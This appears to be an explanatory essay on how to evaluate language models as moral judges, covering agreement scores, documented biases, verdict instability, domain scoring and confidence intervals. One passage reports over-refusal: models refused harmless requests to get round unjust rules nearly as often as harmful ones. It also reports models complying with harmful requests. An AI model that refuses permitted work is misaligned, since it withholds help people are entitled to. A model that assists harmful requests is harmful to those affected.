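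They then checked whether each set of choices fitted a ranking. If a model treats cruelty as worse than cheating and cheating as worse than disloyalty, it should also treat cruelty as worse than disloyalty. If it doesn't, its choices are circular and no ranking can describe them. Only 36 of the 60 sets fitted a ranking even by a loose standard, which required the model to favour the higher-ranked misdeed at least half the time. Only eight fitted when the researchers required 90%.

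The rankings also depended heavily on which misdeed came first in the question. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, swapping the order changed the ranking or how the choices failed to form one. For example, Grok treated deliberately running over a squirrel as worse than sponsoring a bake sale for a husband's rival team in one order, but treated the bake sale as worse when the order was swapped.

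When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, the disorder seemed to disappear. Four of the five models now had a clear ranking, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last, much as most people do. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact and write that the averaged rankings matched none of the models' individual sets. Their detailed results show this for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking does appear among its individual sets, at one severity level in both orders.

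A small invented example shows how an average can have a ranking that none of its parts has.

| Chance that the model picks | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty as worse than cheating | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Cheating as worse than disloyalty | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Cruelty as worse than disloyalty | 30% | 90% | 60% |

In set 1, the model rates cruelty as worse than cheating, cheating as worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty as worse than cruelty. In set 2, all three comparisons are reversed. The average gives a consistent ranking of cruelty, cheating and disloyalty, but the model's ratings don't match that ranking in either set.

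A user asks a question in one order and gets the model's verdict for that order, which the average over both orders may not match. The average may still show the model's real tendency over many questions, because the order of the options is morally irrelevant and asking in both orders is the standard way to cancel its effect. The models' shared ranking may have a simpler explanation. People had rated the physical cruelty as more serious than the disloyalty at every severity level, so the models may have been judging how bad the particular misdeeds were rather than ranking principles. Models that reason before answering might also make steadier choices.

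### What a single score is still good for

A single agreement score makes it easy to compare systems, as Machidon and colleagues note. It also gives a developer who has changed a model a quick way to find out whether something broke. A fall from 90% to 60% agreement with the majority on the same cases would be alarming. If the majority is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, a judge that agrees with it in only 600 can be right in at most 100 of the 400 cases where they disagree. That judge is therefore wrong in at least 300 cases and right in at most 700.

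A very high score is also informative. A judge that agrees in 980 cases is right in between 880 and 920, so overall it is about as reliable as the majority. But all 20 disagreements could be errors about punishment, which would be a tenth of the cases in that domain. A judge that agrees in 900 cases may be right in anywhere from 800 to 1,000, so the score doesn't help much in choosing between judges near that level.

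Scores are comparable only if the tests contain the same mix of cases. If the tester replaced half of her animal cases and half of her punishment cases with honesty cases, Judge C's score would rise from 90% to 95%, though the judge would not have changed. In a similar example from the FDA guidance, agreement between two tests rises from 95.9% to 97.5% only because the study includes more healthy people.

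A single score also varies less by chance, because it draws on all 1,000 cases instead of 200. And results in one domain can be evidence about another. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) examines 56 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and finds that models that do well in one subject generally do well in the others. Scoring each subject in isolation ignores that information. MMLU has an answer key, so doing well across subjects suggests broad competence. The argument is weaker for moral agreement scores, because a judge could match the majority in every domain merely by copying common opinion.

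Testers can report both an overall score and a breakdown. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counted 363 that give scores for some subset of the task, such as the harder questions, and 91 that don't. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) recommends publishing a model's overall accuracy together with a measure of how evenly it performs across subdomains. That measure would flag Judge C, with its two scores of 75%, but not a judge that disagreed with the majority in 20 cases in every domain, even if the 20 on animals were all leads and the 20 on punishment were all errors.

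Reducing noise is also a poor reason to pool the domains when the council is deciding where to defer. With enough cases, a tester could show very precisely that deferring to Judge C everywhere gains nothing, but the council would still miss the chance to correct 50 verdicts on animals.

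## Where current models are biased and where they may be ahead

Judge C is imaginary, but real models also judge unevenly. Several research groups have found that models' moral verdicts are systematically biased by factors unrelated to the merits of the case. Others have found that people rate models' moral advice as highly as a professional ethicist's. Most of this work used models released between 2022 and 2025, so it may not apply to current models.

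### Preferring inaction and preferring "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave people and language models the same realistic dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Their first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set costs and benefits against moral rules. In the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the models are GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The researchers asked the models both to give advice and to answer as a research participant would.

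The models were more altruistic than people in the dilemmas about self-interest. In the other dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias, a tendency to favour doing nothing over acting. Cheung and colleagues found this stronger omission bias again in a second study with 490 people. In that study, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", a bias that people did not share, so rewording a question could change the decision.

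Suppose a woman asks a model about her father, who is on life support and will not recover. She could phrase the choice in two ways.

| What the model favours | "Would you switch the machine off?" | "Would you leave the machine on?" |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | Yes | No |
| Inaction | No | Yes |
| The word "no" | No | No |

A tester who asked only the first question could not tell a bias toward inaction from a bias toward answering "no". Even if she asked a thousand questions of that form, she would overestimate the omission bias of any model that tends to answer "no".

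A model that answers "no" to both questions has contradicted itself, because the machine will be either on or off, and that is a mistake whatever the right moral theory is. Omission bias is harder to call a mistake, since many people think that killing is worse than letting die and would give the answers in the second row themselves. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* similarly argues that anyone who wants to correct a cognitive bias must first choose what the corrected answers should look like. Cheung and colleagues showed that the models favoured inaction more than people did, but it would take a moral argument to show that they favoured it too much.

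PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases also appeared in more naturalistic cases and held across different models and ways of prompting.

### Gender and pronouns

In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) tested whether a verdict depends on who the sentence is about. They wrote 27 versions of each of 550 sentences from the justice part of ETHICS, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard". They changed "I" to "you", "she", "they" or a name, or added that the person was a man, a woman or non-binary. Nine models then classified all 14,850 sentences as fair or unfair.

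The models called sentences about non-binary people fair more often, and sentences about men or sentences that used "you" fair less often. Grok 4 Fast matched the labels best. In the most extreme cases, it was 19.6% more likely to answer "fair" when the subject was one non-binary person in the third person, and 22.9% more likely to answer "unfair" when the sentence addressed a group of men.

This barely changes a model's agreement score. Grok 4 Fast matched the labels on 73.7% of the non-binary versions and 74.6% of the male ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The score barely changes because half of the original sentences are labeled "fair" and half "unfair". If a word makes a model answer "fair" ten percentage points more often in both halves, the model gains ten points on the first half and loses ten on the second, so its overall score stays the same.

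Awkward wording may explain part of the effect. Fernandes and colleagues marked gender with phrases like "as a man", and a person who says that he, as a man, deserves a raise could be offering his sex as a reason. It would be reasonable for a model to read the sentence that way and object. But this doesn't explain the harsher treatment of "you", which adds no such reason.

Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials on nine models, using dilemmas about people with different protected attributes, such as race or sex. They found significant biases in every model, but the preferences varied with the model and the kind of dilemma, so testers can't assume that one model's bias is shared by another.

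### One attribute decides who gets the kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on choosing which of two patients receives the only available kidney. It reused questions that earlier teams had put to people without specified medical training.

When one patient was better off on every count, more than 90% of people typically chose the same patient, and the models chose that patient too. The models differed from people when the considerations conflicted. In one experiment, 289 people and the models compared eight kinds of patient, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People usually favoured the younger patient, unless that patient both drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash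 and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

Economists call such an ordering lexicographic because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. For the DeepSeek models, no amount of drinking or illness could outweigh being 40 years younger. But two of the Gemini models ranked the eight kinds of patient exactly as people did.

The models also rarely hesitated. On one set of 14 questions, people chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time. This comparison is a little unfair, since it sets many people against one model that answered 60 times, and a single person might be just as consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would put its questions to one model repeatedly. Their better evidence comes from a version in which the judge could choose to flip a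 coin. People often took that option and the models almost never did, even when the researchers reworded it as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information".

Hesitation is not always a virtue, though. Hosseini suggests in his university's account of the study, *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), that people may flip the coin because they don't want to be responsible for the outcome. A model that always answers firmly could still be right, but the user can't tell from its firmness which of its verdicts are close calls.

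The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 human choices. One of them, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 58% of people's choices to predicting 77%. The models also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came on questions where people had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where people had flipped. So training can quickly change which patients a model favours, but teaching it when to be unsure is harder.

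Some of what Dickerson and colleagues count as misalignment may be cases where the models are ahead of people. In the hardest cases, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, while people gave more weight to obesity and time on the waiting list. Someone who thinks doctors should save as many years of life as possible would say the models judged better. The study again measures the models against the human majority, so its results can't settle who was right.

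### Verdicts that change with the telling

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 from the forum where Reddit users ask whether they were in the wrong. They used one model to rewrite each post in 11 ways without changing the conflict. They then used four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) to assign blame to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and found the core conflict intact in all of them.

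Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the models' verdicts. That is about what one would expect if the edits had no effect, because the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4–13% of posts when they judged the same text repeatedly. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. These versions used either a first-person narrator who avoided the forum's slang or an outside narrator who described "the main person". Verdicts changed most often in cases where no one seemed to be at fault.

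The format of the question mattered even more. The models judged 1,200 of the posts in three formats. One required the explanation before the verdict, one moved the instructions to a separate system message, and one gave no instructions. Verdicts matched only 67.6% of the time between the two formats with instructions, and 35.7% of the time across all three.

The 35.7% figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary use. Models given no instructions wrote free-form advice, which another model sorted into five verdicts. Human annotators doing the same sorting agreed with each other only 66% of the time. A quarter of the sample was also "no one at fault" cases, the kind most likely to flip. The 67.6% figure does not depend on any sorting, and it is low enough to be worrying. Oh and Demberg had already shown that relabelling the options could change models' verdicts, and Wasson and colleagues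 found that reordering them could too.

### Telling a bias from instability

Some of these results show a bias, in which irrelevant changes push verdicts in one direction. Others show instability, in which verdicts change without any overall direction. To tell them apart, a tester can put each case to the judge in two versions. Let $f_+$ be the share of cases in which the second version draws more blame, and $f_-$ the share in which it draws less. The flip rate and the net shift are

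$$F = f_+ + f_-, \qquad D = f_+ - f_-.$$

Suppose 200 of 1,000 verdicts flip, a rate of 20%. If 100 move towards blame and 100 away from it, the net shift is zero. If 190 move towards blame and 10 away, the net shift is 18 percentage points towards blame. A published flip rate doesn't show the direction of the changes, just as an agreement score doesn't show whether a model that disagrees is ahead or mistaken. The tester also has to ask each version several times, since some verdicts would flip even if the question stayed the same.

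By this standard, the trivial edits mostly exposed instability, but the sentences van Nuenen and Sachdeva added to make the narrator look better or worse shifted the models' judgments in a particular direction. The models blamed the narrator more when she reported that most people thought she had overreacted, and often also when she insisted that she had done nothing wrong. One of these shifts may be reasonable, because a narrator who admits "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" has given the judge evidence about how she behaves.

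A tester can work around a bias because she knows which verdicts to distrust. If a judge tends to say "no", she can require users to ask each question in opposite forms and discard any pair of answers that contradict each other. If a judge is harsher on men, users can remove mentions of the narrator's sex before asking. If a judge always prefers the lighter drinker, she could avoid using it to choose between patients but still use it for other tasks.

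With an unstable judge, she knows that perhaps a fifth of the verdicts would have come out differently, but not which ones. Asking several times and taking the most common answer helps if the variation is random, but not if it depends on the format, because the judge may answer consistently within each format and differently between them. She could use a single format and report results only for that, but she can't control how users tell their stories, which strongly affected the verdicts in this study.

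### Advice that people rate as highly as an expert's

The evidence that models may be ahead of people comes largely from ratings. In an early study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which were which. A harder comparison is with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist.

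Dillion and co-authors (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, reported that Americans found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the advice in Appiah's column. But some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that appeared after the release of GPT-4, the model they tested. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style.

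The participants were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and 18 experts (academics and clergy). Those who rated one reply at a time gave GPT-4 and Appiah about the same marks for usefulness. When participants saw both replies, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The online participants preferred it most clearly, at 59.6%, while the business students were almost evenly split.

The experts chose GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time, but only 11 made the comparison. The confidence interval, converted to percentages, runs from about 34% to 75%, so experts in general might clearly prefer Appiah or clearly prefer GPT-4. The result is still evidence that GPT-4's advice wasn't obviously bad, since people who think about ethics for a living would probably have noticed.

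*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), which has a co-author at Google DeepMind, collected answers to 60 scenarios, with reasons, from 30 ordinary people and two versions of GPT-3.5. Another 153 people then said whether they agreed with the answers and guessed who had written each one. They agreed more with the human answers in non-moral scenarios. In the most personal moral scenarios, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, they agreed more with the models' answers, though the difference was statistically significant only for the newer version.

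Agreement in that study covered both the verdict and the reasons for it. The newer model was less willing than people to sacrifice someone in the personal scenarios, and participants tended to disagree with answers that weighed harms against benefits. Participants may therefore have agreed with the model because it refused to push the man, as many of them would also have refused. They also agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, regardless of who wrote them.

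### Why a high rating is weaker evidence than a correct verdict

A judge that copies the majority gets a higher agreement score than a perfect judge. It can also get higher ratings, because people can only rate advice using their own views. Where most people are mistaken, raters who prefer advice they agree with will mostly choose the popular answer over the right one. The better judge therefore tends to lose the comparisons that could have shown it was better.

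According to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, Appiah himself attributes the Wharton result to GPT-4's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average", and Terwiesch agrees. That explanation makes GPT-4 sound like a judge that copies the majority, and such a judge would be ahead in hardly any domains.

Another problem is that the length and style of a response often sway human raters, according to Seth Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), an essay on his laboratory's work. This is one reason his group now relies less on human raters. Asking for reasons may not solve this. In *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, participants accepted a chatbot's moral advice as readily without reasons as with them, and the same was true of advice attributed to a human adviser.

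Ratings are still some evidence, since raters could have found the advice callous or confused and didn't. But when two replies recommend the same thing and differ only in how kindly they put it, a preference between them isn't evidence about whether the recommendation is right.

### What experts make of newer models

Lazar is more impressed by current models than most philosophers who have written about them. He thinks they are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, and that reasoning about a single written case is a solved or solvable problem. OpenAI has helped fund his research, but he also reports results unflattering to its models.

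Some of his confidence comes from reanalyzing MoReBench with Zhu. For each case in that test, philosophers had listed criteria for a good analysis, and the best models' analyses met about 60–70% of them. Zhu and Lazar pointed out that the models, unlike the philosophers, had never been asked to write a list of criteria. When they asked models to do so, the score rose as high as 89%. The models' original analyses also scored significantly better after the researchers removed ambiguous criteria from the philosophers' lists.

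This is better evidence than a measure of which answers people like, because the criteria concern specific considerations in each case. But it can only show that the models' answers include much the same considerations as the philosophers identified. An answer would have got no credit for including something the philosophers had all overlooked.

In another study, Lazar's group asked models to pick out the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, then asked again with distracting material added. The models picked out much the same features both times. This is an improvement on the 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o and its contemporaries did worse when the cases contained irrelevant detail. However, the study compared each model's answers with and without distractions, so a model that overlooked the same feature both times would also have done well.

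Lazar finds models much weaker at recognising when a rule doesn't deserve to be followed. His group wrote harmless requests for help getting round unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules, and mixed in others that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, while Grok helped with many of the harmful requests. Claude and Gemini told the two kinds apart better, though they too were sometimes overly strict. Lazar blames how companies train models, rather than a lack of ability.

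Models also value outcomes somewhat inconsistently. Lazar and his co-authors wrote sets of seven statements, each describing a better outcome than the one before, and had models choose between these and unrelated outcomes. A coherent judge should choose the better versions at least as often as the worse ones. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, compared with 10% for a model not yet trained to be an assistant. They were less coherent on subjects further from that training, so good results on familiar subjects may not carry over to unusual ones.

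Philosophy Bench, a test by Benedict Brady, gives some idea of how much models released in 2026 differ. It puts 100 workplace and everyday dilemmas to models from four companies. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24% of requests that would break a moral duty, while Grok 4.2 carried out almost anything it was asked to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answers the most when its instructions favoured rules or outcomes. Three models, including Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the answers, so the results could partly reflect the scorers' leanings.

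### Which half of the claim is better supported

None of the four bias studies tested a model from 2026, and neither did the rating studies.

| Study | Models tested | Newest model from |
|---|---|---|
| Cheung and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Claude 3 | 2024 |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Nine, including GPT-4o mini and Grok 4 Fast | 2025 |
| Dickerson and colleagues | Nine, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 |
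| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Qwen2.5 72B | 2025 |
| Garcia and colleagues | Two versions of GPT-3.5 | 2022 |
| Meincke and colleagues | GPT-4 | 2023 |
| Dillion and colleagues | GPT-4o | 2024 |

Both halves of the claim may be out of date. A company could have trained the preference for "no" out of its newer models, and GPT-4o apparently lacked it already. Newer models might also get higher ratings than GPT-4 did. The Wharton researchers told Knowledge at Wharton they were curious whether their results would change if they repeated the experiments now. Philosophy Bench and Lazar's work on unjust rules are more recent but measure other things, so they neither confirm nor overturn the older findings.

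Even so, the evidence that models are biased is much stronger than the evidence that they are ahead. A tester can prove that a judge has made mistakes without knowing any right answers. If the judge gives different verdicts on two morally equivalent versions of a case, at least one verdict is wrong. With a flip rate of $F$, at least $F/2$ of its verdicts across both versions must be wrong. For the retold Reddit stories, that minimum is about 12%, assuming that the point of view is morally irrelevant and each case has one right verdict. To prove that a model is ahead, the tester would have to show that the majority is wrong, and none of the studies in the table does this.

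The bias studies don't show a mixed record either, since people have biases too and may do no better. Cheung and colleagues did compare models with people and found that people did not share the models' preference for "no", but that preference would affect questions about animals as much as questions about punishment. Neither Fernandes and colleagues nor van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave their reworded cases to people, who might have changed their verdicts as often. The results on unjust rules come closest to showing a weakness confined to one domain. The models' apparent strength is in noticing and setting out the considerations in a written case. That would make them useful to someone who wants arguments, but it doesn't yet show that anyone should prefer their verdicts to the majority's.

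## Dividing moral questions into domains and scoring each one

A tester has to decide which verdicts to count together before she can find a mixed record. Judge C's record looked mixed because its thousand cases were sorted into animals, punishment, honesty, promises and family duties. If the tester had instead sorted the same cases alphabetically into five groups, each group would have contained about ten leads and ten errors, and Judge C would have scored about 90% in each.

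### Four ways to draw the lines

Some cases are hard to assign to a domain. For example, a man serving a life sentence for murder has an incurable illness and asks a doctor to help him die. The law allows this for other patients in his condition, but the AI judge answers that the doctor should refuse.

| Domains drawn by | Where the prisoner's request falls |
|---|---|
| Topic | Medicine, punishment |
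| Kind of consideration | Relief of suffering, freedom, justice |
| Who is affected | The prisoner, the doctor, the murder victim's family |
| Suspected source of bias | Preference for inaction, preference for "no", hostility to criminals |

Topics are the easiest kind of domain for users to apply, since a doctor knows whether her question is about medicine. But the same question may be equally about punishment, and the judge could be reliable on one topic and not the other. A topic can also be too broad. Within "animals", a judge might do well on questions about farms and badly on questions about pets.

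Dividing moral questions by kind of consideration is closer to how people reason about morality. Machidon and colleagues adapted ten principles from the philosopher Robert Audi, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping, freedom and gratitude, and had annotators choose among them. But deciding whether the prisoner's request is mainly about freedom or justice largely decides the case. People also seem to classify reasons less consistently than they judge. Pairs of annotators gave the same final verdict 88% of the time, but agreed only 63% of the time on whether an excuse was impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong. Part of that gap is expected, because four options leave more room for disagreement than two.

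One way to divide moral questions is by who they affect, which anyone can work out by reading the case. This division helps find the common moral mistake of leaving somebody out, as Bentham's contemporaries did with animals. It is less useful for finding mistakes about people the judge has noticed. For example, a judge might be right that prisoners should get medical care but wrong about whether they may refuse it.

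Grouping cases by suspected bias should best predict where verdicts will go wrong, if the suspicion is correct. Cheung and colleagues found models that favoured inaction and models that favoured "no". Both biases would lead a judge to refuse the prisoner's request, and so would hostility to murderers. The refusal is therefore weak evidence that the prisoner should be refused. But the tester will miss any bias that hasn't occurred to her, and an ordinary user can't easily tell whether a bias would affect the answer to his question.

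It is probably best to divide published scores mainly by topic, because readers can't use a score unless they can tell whether it covers their question. The tester can still tag each case with the people affected and the likely biases, then check whether scores within a topic differ by tag.

### The generality problem

Philosophers who study knowledge call the difficulty with the prisoner's request the generality problem. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if and only if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) imagine that Smith looks out of a window, sees a maple and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. The events in her eyes and brain that produced this belief happen only once, so only a type of process can be reliable, and hers belongs to an unlimited number of types.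 Forming beliefs by sight is fairly reliable, and recognising a maple by its leaves is more so. Identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction is generally unreliable, but Smith did that too, because the window glass is a solid obstruction.

A judge's verdict raises the same problem. Suppose the judge is right on 92 of 100 medical cases and 70 of 100 punishment cases. Its verdict on the prisoner belongs to both classes. A narrower class, such as prisoners' requests to die, would be more relevant, but it might contain only one tested case, so the score would be either 0% or 100%. The user can't safely rely on the lower figure either, because if eight of the cases are about both medicine and punishment, the judge could have got all eight wrong and still scored 92 and 70.

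Conee and Feldman require any solution to pick out types by a principled rule, give defensible results, and not rely on a prior judgment about which beliefs are justified. They look for such a rule in common sense, science and context, and call the prospects "worse than bleak". Common-sense types, for example, tend to be too broad. A hasty glance is enough to tell that there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has. According to PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers, whether any reply to the problem is satisfactory is still unsettled.

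Our tester can do without a full solution, because she only needs classes that suit a stated use, not an account of which of all possible beliefs are justified. A parole board would want the score on punishment, and a hospital committee would want the score on medicine. If she expects questions from prison doctors, she should write 50 cases about sick prisoners and score those. But she does need a principled rule for assigning cases to classes, and the rule must not depend on how the AI judge performed on those cases.

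### Domains drawn after the results

Conee and Feldman compare picking types of belief-forming process case by case to claiming that horses win races because they are "the suitable type" and deciding what makes a horse suitable only after the race. Similarly, a tester who draws her domains after seeing the verdicts can make any judge look good. For example, she could notice that many of the cases it got right involve farms and publish a near-perfect score on farm ethics.

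Chance alone will often produce an impressive domain. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time on every kind of question, and the tester has 20 domains of 20 cases each. In any one domain, the judge has about a 3.5% chance of getting at least 18 right. The chance that this happens in at least one domain is

$$1 - (1 - 0.035)^{20} \approx 0.51.$$

So about half of testers would find a domain in which this judge scored 90% or more, although it has no special ability in any of them. A tester who tries several ways of sorting the cases is even more likely to find one.

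None of this requires dishonesty. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this problem the garden of forking paths, and they warn in the title of their paper, listed in *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations* (2014), that it can arise without any "fishing expedition". A tester who notices that the judge did badly on cases about jailed parents might move those cases from the punishment domain to the family duties domain. She could give a sensible reason for the move, but she might not have thought of it if the judge had done well.

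*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) discusses a similar mistake about forecasts. A forecaster predicts a year ahead that each of ten winter days in a city has an 80% chance of rain, and it rains on eight of them. Nobody could have known beforehand which two days would be sunny, so it is unreasonable for the mayor to complain that the forecast was too gloomy about those days. It would be equally unreasonable to praise a judge for its accuracy on a group of cases that the tester could identify only from the results.

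The tester should therefore write down her domains before she collects any verdicts, and define them by the content of the case descriptions, never by the judge's answer or the majority label. Two people should then sort the cases into these domains without seeing the verdicts, and she should publish how often they agree. If she later notices an unexpected pattern, she can report it as a guess and test it on new cases, because the cases that suggested the pattern can't also confirm it. She shouldn't ignore such patterns, since testers will probably first notice many real weaknesses this way.

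### When reliability carries over to another domain

However carefully the tester chooses her domains, people will ask the judge about things she didn't test. Suppose it does well on questions about animals, and someone wants to consult it about solitary confinement. As with Bentham on torture, whether its record carries over depends on why it does well. The record should carry over if the judge does well because it gives weight to suffering, whoever suffers, but it may not if the judge was just trained on a lot of writing by animal campaigners.

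Errors can also carry over from one domain to another. A judge that approves of evicting a thief's family because it accepts any punishment that deters will probably also approve of jailing a deserter's parents. If it approves of the eviction only because it is prejudiced against poor families, it may still judge the case of the deserter's parents correctly.

Even when a judge applies the same principle to new cases, its reliability carries over only to those where the principle covers what matters. Conee and Feldman describe a man, Jones, who judges what a philosophy article is about by reading only its last paragraph. This works when the author states the theme there and fails when she doesn't, though Jones does the same thing each time. Similarly, a judge that looks for suffering may misjudge the breaking of a promise to someone who has since died, because nobody suffers from it.

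A tester can check whether two domains share a principle by making a prediction in advance. Say a shared principle would make the judge right on 90% of solitary confinement cases, and a success limited to animals would leave it right on 60%. She tests 20 cases, and the judge gets 17 right. That result is

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.6}\right)^{17}\left(\frac{0.1}{0.4}\right)^{3} \approx 15$$

times as likely if there is a shared principle. If it had got only 14 right, the result would have been about 14 times as likely without one. So a fairly small test can settle the matter, provided the tester knows the right answers to those 20 cases and her two predictions are realistic. It would be much harder to show that reliability carries over to ethics from a field like forecasting, where the answers can be checked.

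She can also vary the victim and keep the suffering fixed, for example by describing the same cramped isolation for a sow in a crate and for a man in a cell. The man should be awaiting trial, since a judge could reasonably treat a convicted man's isolation differently. If the judge condemns only the crate, its concern for animals probably doesn't come from a general concern about suffering.

### The interval around a domain score

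Suppose the judge agrees with the majority on 82 of 100 punishment cases, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on the 100 justice cases of Machidon and colleagues. Another 100 cases of the same kind would have given a slightly different score, so the tester should publish an interval. Many testers don't, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes reporting no uncertainty figure as part of the status quo in AI evaluation.

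For a score $\hat p$ on $n$ cases, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.82$ and $n = 100$, it runs from about 0.73 to 0.88. If the tester kept drawing new sets of 100 cases and calculating the interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the judge's true rate of agreement on cases of this kind.

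The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 0.74 to 0.90, which is not very different. But Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that textbook 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. On small sets, the textbook formula can fail completely. If a judge matches on 20 of 20 cases, the textbook interval has zero width, as if the true rate were certain to be 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

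Larger samples narrow the interval, but slowly. Halving its width takes about four times as many cases.

| Cases in the domain | Agreements | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41 | 0.69 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 82 | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| 400 | 328 | 0.78 to 0.85 |
| 1,600 | 1,312 | 0.80 to 0.84 |

From 82 matches in 100 cases, the tester can't tell whether the judge meets a required level of 80%. She would need about 1,600 cases in this domain to get an interval entirely above 80%. She also can't tell whether the judge does better here than in a domain where it matched on 75 of 100, because the interval for the difference runs from 4 percentage points worse to 18 points better. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, raise the same problem with reports that give only a figure such as "82% overall accuracy".

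The interval also doesn't show whether the 18 disagreements are scattered or are all cases about protesters. This matters because a domain score, like an overall score, depends on the mix of cases. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) treats a domain's reliability as a weighted sum over its subdomains, so a tester could change the weights to suit a user who asks mostly about protests.

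The formula also assumes the cases are independent. If the tester wrote 20 stories and made five versions of each, a judge that misreads one story may get all five versions wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions of the same story, her 100 verdicts provide only about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 0.66 to 0.91. Bowyer and colleagues found that on small sets even the textbook correction for such clusters left intervals too narrow, and they prefer a Bayesian model that represents the clusters directly.

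Most importantly, the interval accounts only for chance in which cases the tester drew. It would be the same whether all 18 disagreements were leads or all 18 were errors.

### Looking at many domains at once

The more domains a tester compares, the more likely she is to find a difference that isn't real. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, give the example of a programme for premature and underweight babies at eight sites. If the programme had no effect anywhere and the researchers tested each site separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding would be $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%.

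The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the eight sites would have to pass at about 0.6%. In the real data, seven sites showed a significant effect without the correction and five with it. Another remedy limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. Six sites passed under that rule.

Suppose our judge scored 82 of 100 on punishment and 94 of 100 on honesty. If its true rates were equal, a gap this large would turn up about 1% of the time. With five domains there are ten pairs to compare, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.5%, and the gap doesn't pass. For the intervals for all five domains to be right together 95% of the time, each needs to be a 99% interval, and the one for punishment widens to 0.70–0.90.

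A tester should use the Bonferroni correction before telling a council that it may rely on the judge in some domain, since a false finding could do real harm. If she is only choosing which domains to investigate next, controlling the false discovery rate makes more sense, because Bonferroni would make her miss real differences.

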